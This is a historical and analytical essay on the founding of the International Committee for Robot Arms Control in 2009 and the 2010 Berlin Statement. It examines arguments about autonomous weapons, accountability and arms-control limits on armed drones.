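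Sharkey wanted to ban development as well as use because he thought a ban on finished weapons would come too late. An autonomous robot is not a weapon until someone arms it, and arming it may be easy. The US armed forces had approved the Predator as a surveillance aircraft. When they added Hellfire missiles, their lawyers decided that the armed version needed no new review because the aircraft and the missile had each already passed one. A government could turn a self-driving scout into an autonomous weapon in the same way.

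Sharkey also feared that states would use the weapons "ready or not". In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake, and he expected governments to use survival as an excuse for using robots too. His fear is a good reason to want a ban, but a government desperate enough to make that excuse might also break a treaty. In *Killing Made Easy* he wrote of the "inevitable proliferation" of autonomous robot weapons.

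The claim that the outcome is "evitable" still holds in a modest form. Nothing about the technology forces governments to adopt it, and people who call it inevitable make it easier for governments to avoid deciding.

### Impossible then, or impossible in principle?

The best reply to Sharkey is that arguments from technical limits weaken as the technology improves. If machines must not choose targets because they cannot recognise civilians, that reason disappears once they can. His 2009 request came with a test that a future machine might pass.

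He did not think all the limits were of the same kind. This is how he qualified them in 2012:

| What a machine could not do | Sharkey's qualification | Could better technology change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell some targets apart in narrow conditions | Possible "within the next fifty years" | Yes, in his view |
| Tell them apart as well as a human, with common sense | "may be computationally intractable" | He doubted it but did not rule it out |
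| Decide whether an attack is proportionate | A "qualitative and subjective" decision | Not by computing power alone, because there is no agreed measure |
| Answer for a mistake | A robot has no agency | No, in his view |

In computing, an "intractable" problem is one that would take impossibly long to solve. Sharkey offered no proof that this one was, and human brains can tell people apart, if imperfectly. In a footnote he accepted that an unexpected discovery could change his mind, but said that nobody should rely on one when innocent lives were at stake. He was less careful in the 2013 slides, which said that robots "cannot" discriminate, be proportionate, reason or be held accountable.

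Sharkey also argued, in a 2013 piece for the United Nations Association in Britain, that people must never delegate the decision to kill humans to machines. Colonel Fetterman had said something close to this in 2007. The argument would apply even to a perfect robot, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks that saving civilians matters more than who decides.

Sharkey's claims about perception look mixed in 2026. In the autumn of 2012, around the time his article appeared, a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Such networks learn from labelled examples, so nobody has to define a rifle or a bus for them. Software now finds people and vehicles in moving video, often recognises faces in a crowd, and can usually tell a gun from an ice cream. Sharkey's estimates of fifty years for narrow conditions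 and 25 years before robots outperformed the BLU-108 were both far too long.

His point about civilians has held up better. A network needs correctly labelled examples, and whether a person is a lawful target often depends on what he is doing and why, which a picture may not show. It is hard to know how well software makes this judgement in combat, because armed forces publish little about its errors. The child with the empty rifle would still be in danger from a machine, and quite possibly from a soldier.

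## The founding of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, September 2009

In August 2009 Sharkey told a meeting in London that the world needed an international debate about autonomous military robots. Palmer (2009) reported for the BBC, in *Call for debate on killer robots*, that Sharkey also credited the American armed forces with mentioning, for the first time, that they had ethical concerns to resolve. Sharkey was presumably thinking of the Air Force plan from that May, although he left out its paragraph on ethics when he quoted it in later articles.

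In early September three academics joined him in Sheffield for a two-day meeting. TMCnet's *New Group Aims to Curb Military Use of Robots* (2009) listed them as Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at Dortmund University of Technology, Robert Sparrow of the Centre for Human Bioethics at Monash University in Australia, and Peter Asaro, a philosopher at Rutgers University in New Jersey. By the end of the meeting the four had founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). It still had only four members when Altmann described it to an Austrian interviewer in *Uninhabited Systems and Arms Control* (2010).

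Sharkey said they founded the committee because hardly anyone was discussing robots in war at an international level. In *Humans versus robots*, a 2010 report for the British website Left Foot Forward, he told Gibson that he brought knowledge of the technology and Altmann brought experience of regulating nuclear weapons and nanotechnology. The other two founders worked on just war theory, the branch of philosophy concerned with when a war is justified and how soldiers may fight it.

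Altmann gave more specific reasons. Armed forces were putting weapons on uninhabited vehicles at an increasing rate, and American and British remote-control strikes were killing many non-combatants. His only reason about autonomy was that people were seriously discussing computers that would decide whom to kill.

### Sparrow: who answers for a death?

In "Killer Robots", the 2007 article that Sharkey drew on, Sparrow imagined an aircraft with sophisticated artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft has made no error. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asked whom a court should try instead. His argument has five steps:

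1. An army fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the people it kills. To kill without anyone having to answer is to treat the enemy like vermin, and it also makes prosecuting war crimes impossible.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the machine could attack the wrong target, and a machine that learns will make choices they could not predict. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
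3. The commander cannot fairly answer either. An artillery officer accepts the risk that a shell will land off target, but this machine chose its own target, and the commander's orders did not determine the choice.
4. The machine cannot answer, because nobody can punish something that does not suffer. If it could suffer as people do, it would count morally as a person. Losing it would then be as bad as losing a soldier, which defeats the purpose of building it.
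5. That leaves nobody, so it is wrong to send such weapons to war.

Sparrow compared the machines to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders do not fully control them, but who are too young to be held responsible.

The step about the commander is the easiest to attack, because people can accept responsibility in advance for things they will not control. Champagne and Tonkens's *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* calls this "blank check" responsibility and suggests that someone of high enough standing could take it on. Ministers sometimes resign over failures they knew nothing about, and in some countries the owner of a dangerous animal must pay for the harm it does, however careful the owner was. But going to prison for a massacre is much worse than resigning or paying damages, and a junior officer may not be free to refuse the responsibility.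 Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* would instead divide the responsibility along the military chain of command.

Sparrow had partly anticipated this. He ended the 2007 article by saying that using the weapons would be unfair either to the people they might kill or to the officer who took the blame. In *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots*, Sparrow (2010) expected armed forces to blame the officer. He called this "strict liability", under which the commander answers for every death whatever precautions he took, and thought that armies must insist on it if they ever used such machines. Calling this unfair is a much weaker objection than saying that nobody can be responsible. A government could accept occasional unfairness to an officer if the weapons saved civilians.

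Sparrow's argument also covers fewer weapons than it seems to. In the 2010 interview he said that the operator is responsible for what a tele-operated weapon does. He compared a machine that reacts automatically, even one with a very sophisticated computer, to a landmine, for which the people who designed it, laid it or ordered its use are responsible. Responsibility becomes hard to assign only if we would want to say that the robot itself decided to kill, and he thought no existing military robot came close to that. By this reasoning, Phalanx and the Harpy would belong with the landmine, and so would the simple targeting program that Sharkey feared. Sharkey therefore could not rely on Sparrow's argument against the weapons he thought most likely.

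Sparrow later changed his argument for a ban. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he accepted that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in narrow settings was stronger than critics had acknowledged. He still wanted a prohibition because he thought that leaving a robot to choose whom to kill fails to respect the enemy's humanity.

If a person approves every shot, the problem of responsibility mostly disappears. The manager of the US Army's Future Combat Systems programme assured Sparrow that this would be the rule. Sparrow agreed that it would work for a while, but he expected armies to abandon it because combat is fast and radio links are vulnerable. By 2010 he was calling the official promise "a politically expedient fiction". He also noticed that human approval may not be enough. Engineers were developing software that would sort a fighter pilot's sensor data into icons for friend and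 foe. If an icon is wrong and the pilot fires, he has made the decision using information he had no time to check. The crew of the Vincennes had a similar problem, except that a sailor had supplied the wrong label.

### Altmann: limits before anyone has the weapon

Altmann came to robots through disarmament, which he had researched as a physicist for 25 years. His work included sensors that could check whether countries were keeping their agreements. In 2000 and 2001 he studied very small military robots for a German project on preventive arms control, which means assessing a military technology before armed forces have it. Researchers ask whether the technology would undermine existing treaties or the laws of war, make rivals more likely to attack each other, or endanger people in peacetime. If it would, governments should agree on limits before their armies depend on it.

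British Pugwash's *Armed robots and military nanotechnology* (2010), a summary of a talk Altmann gave in London, lists the treaties he wanted to build on, including the conventions on chemical and biological weapons and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The last was a discouraging example, because the United States had left it in 2002 to build more missile defences than it allowed. The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons is a better one, since governments agreed on it before the weapons had spread. Arkin mentioned that ban to ISN Security Watch (2009) as an example of how the laws of war respond to new technology.

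For robots, Altmann wanted a law requiring a human to make every decision to release a weapon. That is the strict meaning of "in the loop", and he called it the minimum. He also wanted remotely controlled weapons to destroy themselves if they lost contact with their operators. Singer's officers, by contrast, had worried about a robot "fighting blind" and wanted it to be able to carry on.

He thought the existing rules on distinction and proportionality ruled out autonomous attack for one or two decades, because machines would not reach human judgement before then. His evidence included RoboCup, a robot football competition whose organisers hoped to beat the human world champions by the middle of the century. This is weak evidence, because a football robot needs legs and balance that an armed aircraft does not. He had a better argument for adding an explicit ban to the general rules. He expected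 military and political pressure to bring the weapons into use before they could meet the legal standard.

Altmann partly agreed with Arkin. He accepted that if robots consistently did better than people, one could argue that the law and ethics of war would require armies to replace their soldiers with them. But he thought that machines at or above human level would raise dangers far beyond war, perhaps to human existence, and that a general ban on developing them might then be rational. Enforcing the ban might require a democratic world authority with a monopoly of force.

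### Sparrow: drones that wait offshore

Sparrow had also made a conventional arms-control case. In *Predators or Plowshares?* (2009), he complained that most critics of robot weapons stopped at asking for more ethical debate. He was not much troubled by killing at a distance, because people already tolerated shelling from battleships and area bombing by B-52s, but he worried more about how wars start.

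Like Korb, Sparrow thought that governments might go to war more readily if it cost them no soldiers. Armed uninhabited aircraft and submarines could also wait for long periods just outside another country's territory, ready to attack. That country would have very little time to work out whether an attack had begun, so it might launch its own forces by mistake. If its own robots followed the intruders, a collision or a misread signal could start the fighting. All this could happen even with a human in the loop of every weapon, but machines that decided for themselves when to fire would increase the risk. On this point Sparrow cited Adams's 2001 article, as Singer and Arkin had.

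His proposals were mostly practical:

- limit how far the weapons can travel and how long they can stay out
- if governments refuse, keep armed ones a set distance from other countries in peacetime
- at the very least, limit the destructive power of long-range systems
- find some way to resist the development of autonomous weapons

Sparrow admitted that the last of these would be very hard to enforce. University research on robot football or search and rescue also has military uses. Inspectors would have to judge a weapon by its software, the problem that Krishnan's partial ban faced, and engineers can test new software in simulations that outsiders won't see. Range and payload are easier to check, which is a good reason for a treaty to cover them even if the machine's decisions are the greater worry.

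He also thought the United States had little reason to negotiate while it was so far ahead, but that other countries might catch up within two or three decades, partly by using commercial components. They did so sooner, and Russia and Ukraine have both built huge numbers of armed drones from such parts. This has not yet led to the limits he hoped for.

### Asaro: better targeting is not enough

Asaro had written about the history of theories of the mind and made *Love Machine*, a 2001 documentary about robots and emotion, before he turned to military robots. In 2008 he published "How Just Could a Robot War Be?", in which he considered, among other questions, whether a country could justly intervene if robots took over its neighbour. According to a magazine summary quoted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Peter Mario Asaro*, he concluded that just war theory made robot soldiers neither completely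 acceptable nor completely unacceptable.

Asaro took a firmer line in *Military Robots and Just War Theory* (Asaro, 2010), an interview for which he received the questions in the summer of 2009. He called for an international ban on all autonomous lethal systems and for "significant human involvement" whenever any other weapon killed, leaving negotiators to settle what that phrase meant. The two positions are compatible, because he did not think a ban needed proof that the weapons were always unjust, since governments ban weapons when they see a shared interest in doing so.

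Arkin had said that robots might one day tell fighters from civilians better than soldiers do. Asaro replied that this would still not justify letting them kill. He argued that it can be wrong to kill an enemy soldier who is retreating just before certain defeat, even though the law allows it. He also argued that if a fighter threatens only a robot, it is not clear that anyone may kill him. Unlike some of Sharkey's objections, these would still hold if sensors improved greatly. But they set a higher standard than the law sets for soldiers.

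Asaro also answered the claim that some decisions have to be made too quickly for people. In the 1980s, supporters of the American "Star Wars" missile defence plan had argued that the response to a nuclear attack should be automatic. Asaro pointed out that such an attack might be much less likely than a malfunction. If, for illustration, the yearly chance of an attack were one in 10,000 and that of a disastrous false alarm were one in 1,000, the automatic system would be ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe as to face the attack it was built for. The argument is weaker against Phalanx, because the attacks it defends against are more likely and a mistake, though it may be fatal, would not end a civilisation.

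He liked one part of Arkin's work, the ethical governor. He suggested that it could warn a human operator who was about to kill someone wrongly, and that the operator would have to override it to continue.

### The five points of the mission statement

The founders drew on all this in a text of about 130 words. In ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) they called on the international community to start discussing, urgently, an arms control regime for military robots. An arms control regime is a set of agreed limits on a class of weapon, with ways to check that countries comply. They proposed that the discussion should consider five points:

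| Point to consider | The worry behind it | Would it still matter if a person approved every shot? |
|---|---|---|
| The weapons' potential to lower the threshold of armed conflict | Governments will go to war more readily | Yes |
| Prohibiting the development, deployment and use of armed autonomous unmanned systems | Machines will decide to kill people | No |
| Limiting the range and weapons of "man in the loop" systems, and deployments that threaten other states | Surprise attacks and wars by mistake | Yes, since it covers only these weapons |
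| Banning nuclear weapons on unmanned systems | New nuclear carriers will undermine treaties | Yes |
| Prohibiting the development, deployment and use of robot space weapons | An arms race in orbit, and war by accident | Yes |

Most of the list is therefore ordinary arms control, and only the prohibition of autonomous systems depends on who decides to fire.

That point ends with the best-known words in the text, "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". These words appear in a list of things that a discussion "should consider", so the founders had not formally demanded a ban, although the words state a flat moral rule when read alone. The founders may have thought that governments would more easily agree to talk than to disarm. Nobody paid much attention to the difference. When the interviewer asked Altmann for the committee's recommendations, he recited the list,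 and Gibson reported everything after the first point as ICRAC's goals.

The two halves of the point also differ in scope. The first would prohibit any armed autonomous unmanned system, including one that attacks only missiles or radars, while the second applies only to machines that decide to kill people. John Canning's proposal that machines should target other machines might satisfy the second half but would violate the first. The founders did not define "autonomous" or say whether they wanted to ban the Harpy.

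The founders used "man in the loop" only once, in the point about limits on range, weapons and deployment. American officials offered the human in the loop as a reassurance, but the founders used the phrase to identify weapons they thought still needed restricting. When a Predator crew approves every missile, humans still decide whom to kill, but governments may still find war too easy and neighbouring countries may still feel threatened by armed drones along their borders.

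The founders already had an example in Pakistan, where American drones were killing people in a country with which the United States was not at war. Asaro thought the drones allowed a military presence that neither government could otherwise have accepted politically, and Sparrow took the strikes as a sign that the threshold for using force had already fallen. The strikes do show that a remotely controlled weapon can make force easier to use, but not that the United States would have refrained from attacking without one, since in 1998 it had fired cruise missiles at Afghanistan and Sudan without risking a pilot.

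Sharkey had another reason for covering both kinds of weapon. He told Gibson that outsiders would soon be unable to tell whether a person was flying a robot, only firing its weapons, or doing neither. His examples included the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry robot. If he was right, a treaty that banned autonomous weapons but put no limits on remotely controlled ones would be very hard to verify.

The proposed ban on nuclear-armed unmanned systems came largely from Altmann, who feared that countries would use new uninhabited aircraft to get around treaties limiting missiles and bombers. Taken literally, it would also have covered nuclear cruise missiles, which are also unmanned, and a year later in Berlin the founders limited it to new kinds of system. In 2019 the United States and Russia abandoned one of the treaties Altmann wanted to protect, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, after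 a dispute about a Russian missile rather than an uninhabited aircraft.

Asaro supported the point about space by arguing that destroying a few satellites could create enough debris to start a chain of collisions and make orbit almost unusable for everyone. He found it odd that the United States, which had the most satellites to lose, was blocking a treaty.

In the committee's first public text, the founders mentioned danger to civilians but not distinction, proportionality or responsibility. They therefore left out Sharkey's main legal arguments and Sparrow's best-known one.

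### First coverage, and the claim of 2014

On 25 September 2009, ISN Security Watch cautiously described the new committee's purpose as investigating how some armed systems could be limited or "perhaps even prohibited, if necessary". Five days later, in *Campaign asks for international treaty to limit war robots*, Fleming (2009) introduced the committee to New Scientist readers as a campaign. Sharkey told the magazine that "we seem to be rushing headlong" into autonomous weapons without real concern for civilians. TMCnet's report also covered the proposed bans on space weapons and on nuclear-armed robots.

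In October 2010 The Register (2010), a British technology news site, wrote dismissively that nobody serious had paid attention to Sharkey's fears and that he had set up ICRAC to change this. The remark left out his co-founders, who had each published on the subject before they met in Sheffield. But it was partly right about the lack of attention. Altmann said in 2010 that few governments had responded and that most robotics and AI researchers had not taken up the problem. The committee was, however, regularly invited to conferences, including military ones.

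In May 2014, 87 countries attended a four-day meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva, held under a United Nations treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. Asaro spoke, and Sharkey debated Arkin. Sharkey (2014) announced in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* that the committee had fulfilled the first part of its founding statement.

This claim was fair as regards the request for a discussion, which governments were now holding, although they had taken almost five years to begin. It is harder to say how much of the credit belonged to ICRAC. The committee had helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, but by then Human Rights Watch and Christof Heyns, the UN expert who proposed a moratorium, had also pressured governments. Only five participants called for a ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan.

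Sharkey's announcement quoted the points about the threshold of conflict and the prohibition of autonomous systems, but left out the three about remotely controlled, nuclear-armed and space weapons. The Geneva meeting dealt only with autonomous weapons, so it did not cover a Predator with a person approving every shot.

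## The Berlin workshop and statement, September 2010

Few governments had answered ICRAC's call for a discussion, so the committee held one itself. On 20 September 2010 it opened a three-day workshop in Berlin on limiting armed tele-operated and autonomous systems. The German Foundation for Peace Research funded the workshop and was also funding an 18-month study of armed uninhabited vehicles that Altmann directed.

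The organisers wanted to make a first systematic attempt to work out what arms control for robots could look like, according to Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung's *Arms Control for Robots* (2010). They expected to produce recommended limits and ways to check that countries kept to them. They planned to invite most of the scholars who had written about the ethics, law or security effects of uninhabited vehicles, some people from military research and planning, the Red Cross, some politicians or their staff, and a few campaign groups.

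Bowcott (2010), in *Robot warfare*, a preview for the Guardian, reported that military advisers, human rights lawyers, peace activists and Red Cross representatives were taking part. On their blog, Wallach and Allen (2010) named 18 expected participants, including themselves, Arkin, Uta Zapf, a Social Democrat in the German parliament, and Elizabeth Quintana of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research group. The list doesn't prove that all 18 came, but Arkin did, since Wallach mentioned a few days later that the two had been in Berlin together.

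The workshop ended with a vote on a text now known as the Berlin Statement. The vote took place on 22 September 2010, according to *Expert Workshop on Limiting Armed Tele-Operated and Autonomous Systems* (2010), a copy of the text that the Swiss online magazine Untergrund-Blättle published that December. Moral Machines' *Call to Establish an Arms Control Regime for Robots* (2010) quoted part of the text on 25 September, so the committee's website seems to be wrong in dating it to October. The organisers may have finished collecting signatures in October, since the endorsers' names were still to follow, according to the Swiss copy.

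### Five beliefs

In 2009 the founders had proposed that a discussion "should consider" various limits. The Berlin majority also called for a discussion, but they wrote that an arms control regime was urgently needed and listed what it should prohibit and restrict. They added the legal arguments that the founders had left out, writing that autonomous weapons may lead to more indiscriminate and disproportionate force and make it harder to tell who is responsible for war crimes.

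They then set out five beliefs, one of which was that the long-term risks of both tele-operated and autonomous weapons outweigh any short-term benefits. Altmann had already explained why the benefits might not last. He accepted that an armed drone watching a place could in principle strike more precisely, but only while one side has drones and the other doesn't. Once both sides have them and jam each other's radio links, he argued, operators will see much less. The war in Ukraine has shown he was right about the jamming, although armies have responded partly with software that can finish an attack after the link fails.

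If the risks outweigh the benefits for both kinds of weapon, it is odd that the participants wanted to ban only one. They may have been realistic, since a ban on all armed drones would have had little chance of success.

The statement also held that machines must not decide on the use of force, and that at least one person must be legally accountable for each such decision and its foreseeable consequences. The engineering professor David Webb, who was due to speak at a London conference on drones two days before the workshop, had raised the question of accountability in the Guardian. If robots killed somebody by mistake, he asked, "do you put the robot on trial?" Under the Berlin statement, a person would always take the decision and could be tried for it. This avoids Sparrow's problem of responsibility by ruling out the weapons that cause it.

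The Red Cross was less worried. In the ICRC's *Round table on new weapon technologies and IHL*, the closing speaker at a September 2011 meeting was not convinced that autonomous weapons would end accountability, because somebody always switches the robot on. This means there is someone to question, but it doesn't settle whether it would be fair to punish that person for a choice the machine made.

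The participants also believed that these weapons speed up war and make it harder for people to decide responsibly. Adams and Arkin had both expected speed to push people out of the decision, and Arkin thought machines could cope with it. The majority in Berlin treated speed as something governments could limit. But the claim that these weapons speed up war is too broad. Patriot crews had only seconds to decide because incoming missiles are fast, and a Predator crew can watch a house for hours, longer than a jet pilot can. The claim better fits the plans for one person to control a swarm, since an operator with ten aircraft can give each only a tenth of his attention.

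The belief about asymmetry is a warning to the countries that own the weapons. An enemy who cannot reach their soldiers may attack their civilians at home instead. Faisal Shahzad, who had tried to set off a car bomb in Times Square that May, told a New York court in June that American drone strikes were among his reasons. He also named the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, so his case doesn't show that drones alone provoke such attacks. In Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung's *Unbemannte bewaffnete Systeme* (2013), the German peace researcher Michael Brzoska made the same argument as the Berlin participants. But he added that the only reaction anyone had yet observed from the Taliban and al-Qaida was to decentralize their decision-making further.

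The last belief was that an uninhabited vehicle has no special right to violate another state's sovereignty. Few lawyers would disagree, because a drone needs permission to enter a country's airspace just as a piloted aircraft does. The participants were presumably thinking of the American strikes in Pakistan. The legal argument over those strikes was mostly about whether Pakistan had consented and whether the United States was defending itself. It would have been much the same if pilots had flown the missions, although drones make it more tempting to enter another state's territory.

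### Three prohibitions

The participants wanted the regime to prohibit:

- the "further development, acquisition, deployment, and use" of armed autonomous robot weapons
- nuclear weapons on any new kind of uninhabited system, whether or not a person steers it
- robotic weapons in space, at every stage from development to use

The word "further" makes the ban on autonomous weapons ambiguous. If it applies only to development, Israel would have to stop using the Harpy. If it applies to the whole list, Israel could perhaps keep the Harpys it had but not buy more. The participants also didn't define "autonomous", so it is unclear whether the Harpy counts.

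The ban on nuclear arms covers only new kinds of system, so it doesn't apply to existing missiles. The ban on space weapons is probably broader than it looks, because no country keeps soldiers in orbit and almost any weapon there would be robotic. It is less clear whether the ban covers missiles fired at satellites from ships, like the one an American Aegis cruiser used to destroy a failing US satellite in 2008.

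### Four restrictions

Three of the four restrictions apply only to tele-operated weapons, and the one on size covers any uninhabited weapon:

| What governments should limit | What this might prevent | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Range and payload | Surprise attacks deep inside other countries | An aircraft with a short range can take off from a ship or a neighbouring country |
| Number, by class and capability | Arms races and very large swarms | Governments must agree on which drones belong in which class |
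| Endurance, meaning how long a system can operate | Armed drones that wait for days near a border | Operators have less time to check a target |
| Weapons below a minimum size | Tiny weapons that are easy to hide and spread | Small drones are cheap, and anyone can buy the parts |

The participants gave no figures, but Altmann had pointed to an existing model for range and payload. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of export rules agreed by some supplier countries, covers uninhabited aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. A Reaper exceeds that payload, but a Predator does not. The rules have no such threshold for some drones that can spray aerosols, and Altmann suggested extending this stricter treatment. But export rules don't stop members from building the weapons for themselves, and some producers are not members.

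Limits on numbers also had a precedent in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which capped tanks, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons. Altmann worried that countries would undermine the treaty by disagreeing about which armed drones counted as combat aircraft or attack helicopters, or by building armed ground robots that fell outside its definitions.

The participants did not mention one drawback of the limit on endurance. The crew of a drone that can circle for a day can wait for children to leave a house before firing. If governments shortened flight times to make neighbouring countries feel safer, crews might have to fire sooner and with less information.

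Altmann had long been interested in minimum size limits for weapons. Steve Wright of Leeds Metropolitan University, who spoke at the workshop about terrorists obtaining drones, told the Guardian it was naive to think that drones would stay in government hands. A treaty limiting small weapons would only partly address Wright's concern, because it would bind states but not terrorist groups. Small armed drones have since become one of the most common weapons in Ukraine.

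### "Control, determine, or decide"

The word "loop" does not appear in the Berlin Statement. In 2009 the founders had used "man in the loop" for remotely controlled weapons, but in Berlin the participants called them "tele-operated", which describes how the weapons work without implying any deeper human control. They stated the moral rule as a limit on machines, which may not "control, determine, or decide upon the application of force or violence".

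This wording makes the rule harder to evade. Even if Arkin argued that a human is in the loop because a commander defined the mission, he could not say that the robot in that mission decides nothing.

The most important addition is "determine". Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, who presented the first draft in Berlin, later wrote that it includes "the narrowing of options", in ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, an essay that gives his own view and not the committee's. Suppose software scans 500 vehicles on a road and shows an operator three, and he approves an attack on one. He is in the loop in the strict sense, because nothing fires without him, but the software has already excluded 497 vehicles that he never saw, and he may not know why it chose the other three. The Patriot crews who accepted a false classification from their computer in 2003 were in a similar position.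 In both cases, an official could keep a promise that a person would approve every shot, but the machine might still have determined the outcome.

Every sensor and every staff officer narrows somebody's options, so the rule, taken literally, would forbid most modern weapons. A radar shows only what it detects, and the bombsight on a B-17 set the moment of release. A workable version would need a threshold, such as whether the operator had enough time and independent information to reject the machine's recommendation. The participants left "rigorous and specific definitions" to the governments that would negotiate a treaty.

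They also did not repeat the word in their list of prohibitions, which bans "armed autonomous robot weapons". A weapon that waits for an operator's approval would not normally count as autonomous. So a system that picks targets for a hurried operator to approve violates the moral rule, but their proposed regime might not ban it.

Gibson, who reported on the workshop, understood ICRAC's rule more narrowly. In the comments under his article, he told a reader that by "make decisions" the committee meant choosing a target by heat, the way someone walks, or something similar. That reading is easier to put into a treaty, but it does not address an operator who merely approves the machine's choice.

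### The footnote

The participants attached a long footnote to the rule, in which they listed decisions that people must make:

- to kill or use lethal force against a human being
- to use injurious or incapacitating force against a human being
- to begin combat between military units
- to begin a war, whether against a state or another armed group

The list therefore covers much more than killing. Singer had been willing to let robots use non-lethal weapons on their own, which the Berlin rule would forbid. Altmann had studied such weapons and thought they could be harmful. A powerful loudspeaker developed by the United States could permanently damage the hearing of people within about 50 metres in seconds. He also suspected that mounting non-lethal weapons on uninhabited vehicles might increase violence.

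The items about starting combat and war address a different danger, that two countries' machines could begin fighting each other before anyone has decided they should. Altmann and Sparrow had been making this argument about accidental war. Because the danger exists even when no human is a target, it is also a reason to restrict machines that attack only other machines, the kind John Canning had proposed.

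The participants then allowed that governments might exempt automation that "has long been customary" in weapons and security systems, or automation for which there is a compelling need "to protect human life from immediate threats". Without these exceptions, countries with modern navies would probably have ignored the statement.

Both exceptions could easily grow. The exception for custom benefits whoever automated first, and it covers more weapons as time passes. The Harpy had been in service for well over a decade by 2010 and for about three decades by 2026. Landmines are older, although most governments have banned them. The exception for protecting life could cover a sentry robot that shoots at anyone who seems to be aiming at a soldier. It could also cover Gordon Johnson's robots, which would return fire at once, if they were escorting troops.

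The participants tried to prevent this by rejecting "military necessity" as an excuse. They wrote that the world should not accept the claim that robots need to make their own decisions about violence to defend themselves or to win. By this reasoning, a machine might fire by itself to protect people but not itself. This contradicts the legal position that Singer attributed to the Pentagon, that drones have a right to self-defence. It also fits surprisingly well with Arkin's strongest argument, that robots can hold their fire because they don't need to protect themselves.

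At the end of the footnote, the participants accepted that the rule may make armed robots less effective, especially against each other, and welcomed this. They called the rule "concrete, equitable, verifiable and enforceable", but did not explain how anybody would verify it. Inspectors can count and measure aircraft, but they would still have to tell whether a person or a program is in charge, a problem Sharkey described to Gibson the same week. The organisers had expected the workshop to produce recommendations on verification, but the statement contains none.

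### Three weapons under the rule

| Weapon | What the regime would probably do | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Predator, with a crew firing each missile | Allow it, but limit its range, payload, numbers and endurance, and keep nuclear weapons off it | Whether the crew still decides if software picks the targets |
| Phalanx gun in automatic mode | Exempt it, because it is an old system that protects a crew from incoming missiles | Whether a new gun of the same type would qualify, or one on a ship with nobody aboard |
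| Aegis in automatic mode | Exempt it when it fires at incoming missiles | Whether it may fire at piloted aircraft by itself |

Aegis is the hard case. It dates from the 1980s, so its automatic mode is arguably customary, and it defends hundreds of sailors. But its missiles can hit aircraft more than 100 kilometres away, and aircraft at that distance are often not an immediate threat. Shooting one down also kills its crew and may start combat between two countries' forces, and the footnote reserves decisions to kill or to start combat for people. On the most natural reading, then, a ship could use automatic mode against missiles but not against aircraft, and its crew would have to switch modes under pressure.

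Gubrud later proposed a similar limit. He would have exempted automatic fire only against weapons heading for a place with people in it, and he wanted crews to supervise such systems continuously and keep them switched off until there was warning of an attack.

### Who signed and who did not

The statement passed by a majority, but its text doesn't give the vote count. Twenty-one people endorsed it by name. Besides the four founders, they included Krishnan, Wallach, Allen, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, and Steve Wright. Ten of them worked in Germany, five in the United States, four in Britain and one each in the Netherlands and Australia. No one signed from Pakistan or Afghanistan, where most of the drone strikes took place, or from Russia or China.

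Ten of the 18 people whom Wallach and Allen had expected are missing from the list, including Arkin, Zapf and Quintana. Some participants could not vote or sign because of their employers, and others had left early, so a missing name does not show opposition to the statement. Arkin's absence does fit his later views, since he supported a moratorium but thought a ban premature.

The note above the endorsed text on ICRAC's website mentions disagreements about the details and about the underlying questions of ethics, policy and political strategy, but does not link them to particular people or clauses. Sharkey's comments to the press are a better guide to what was disputed. He said that participants did not reach consensus on all the issues, but agreed that states must act to prevent the indiscriminate use of armed robots. Everyone also accepted that the weapons raised ethical and strategic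 problems, above all because of civilian casualties and the weapons' rapid spread. Neither point requires a ban on autonomous weapons or a limit on drones, so some participants probably refused to accept those demands.

The limits on drones were likely to cause disagreement, because someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill can still accept a Predator, whose crew decides. Some participants were military advisers whose governments were using drones. The Guardian reported that British-controlled Reapers had opened fire 84 times by that April, and the Ministry of Defence told the newspaper that their crews followed the same rules as pilots of ordinary combat aircraft. Manufacturers added that a drone does not always have to fire first, because no pilot is at risk.

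Altmann replied that a drone crew sees only video and can only shoot, whereas soldiers on the spot could check someone's identity, search him for weapons or arrest him. This is true, but it applies almost as much to a piloted jet, and he admitted that pilots have limited information too. An interviewer asked him about the September 2009 air strike near Kunduz, in which a German officer ordered the bombing of two stolen fuel trucks surrounded by a crowd. Altmann thought armed drones would probably have made no difference. According to press accounts, the officer had turned down the pilots' offers to fly over first and scare people away.

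The case for restricting drones depends less on what happens in each strike than on how easily governments start using force and what happens when rival countries also have drones. People could reasonably disagree about that in 2010. Linking drones to autonomous weapons also had a political drawback, because a government willing to give up autonomous weapons might not have wanted to give up its Reaper drones.

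### The press, and the objection about Dresden

In October The Register's *Fruitcake profs demand strict curbs on killer robots* made fun of the event. Much of the article was about the organisers, including Sharkey's membership of the actors' union, Sparrow's interest in male pregnancy and Asaro's documentary about robots and love. It also noted that when Sharkey said "everyone" agreed, he meant the people who had come to his workshop.

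Sharkey's position had some support even at an industry event. In August 2010 Gerhard Dabringer, the editor of the Austrian book of interviews, had surveyed people at a trade association's convention for unmanned vehicles in Denver. According to the summary that Wallach and Allen posted on the blog, respondents generally approved of robotic combat systems but preferred a "man in the loop", and generally did not approve of weapons that fire autonomously. A majority saw a need for new international law. The summary does not give the number of respondents.

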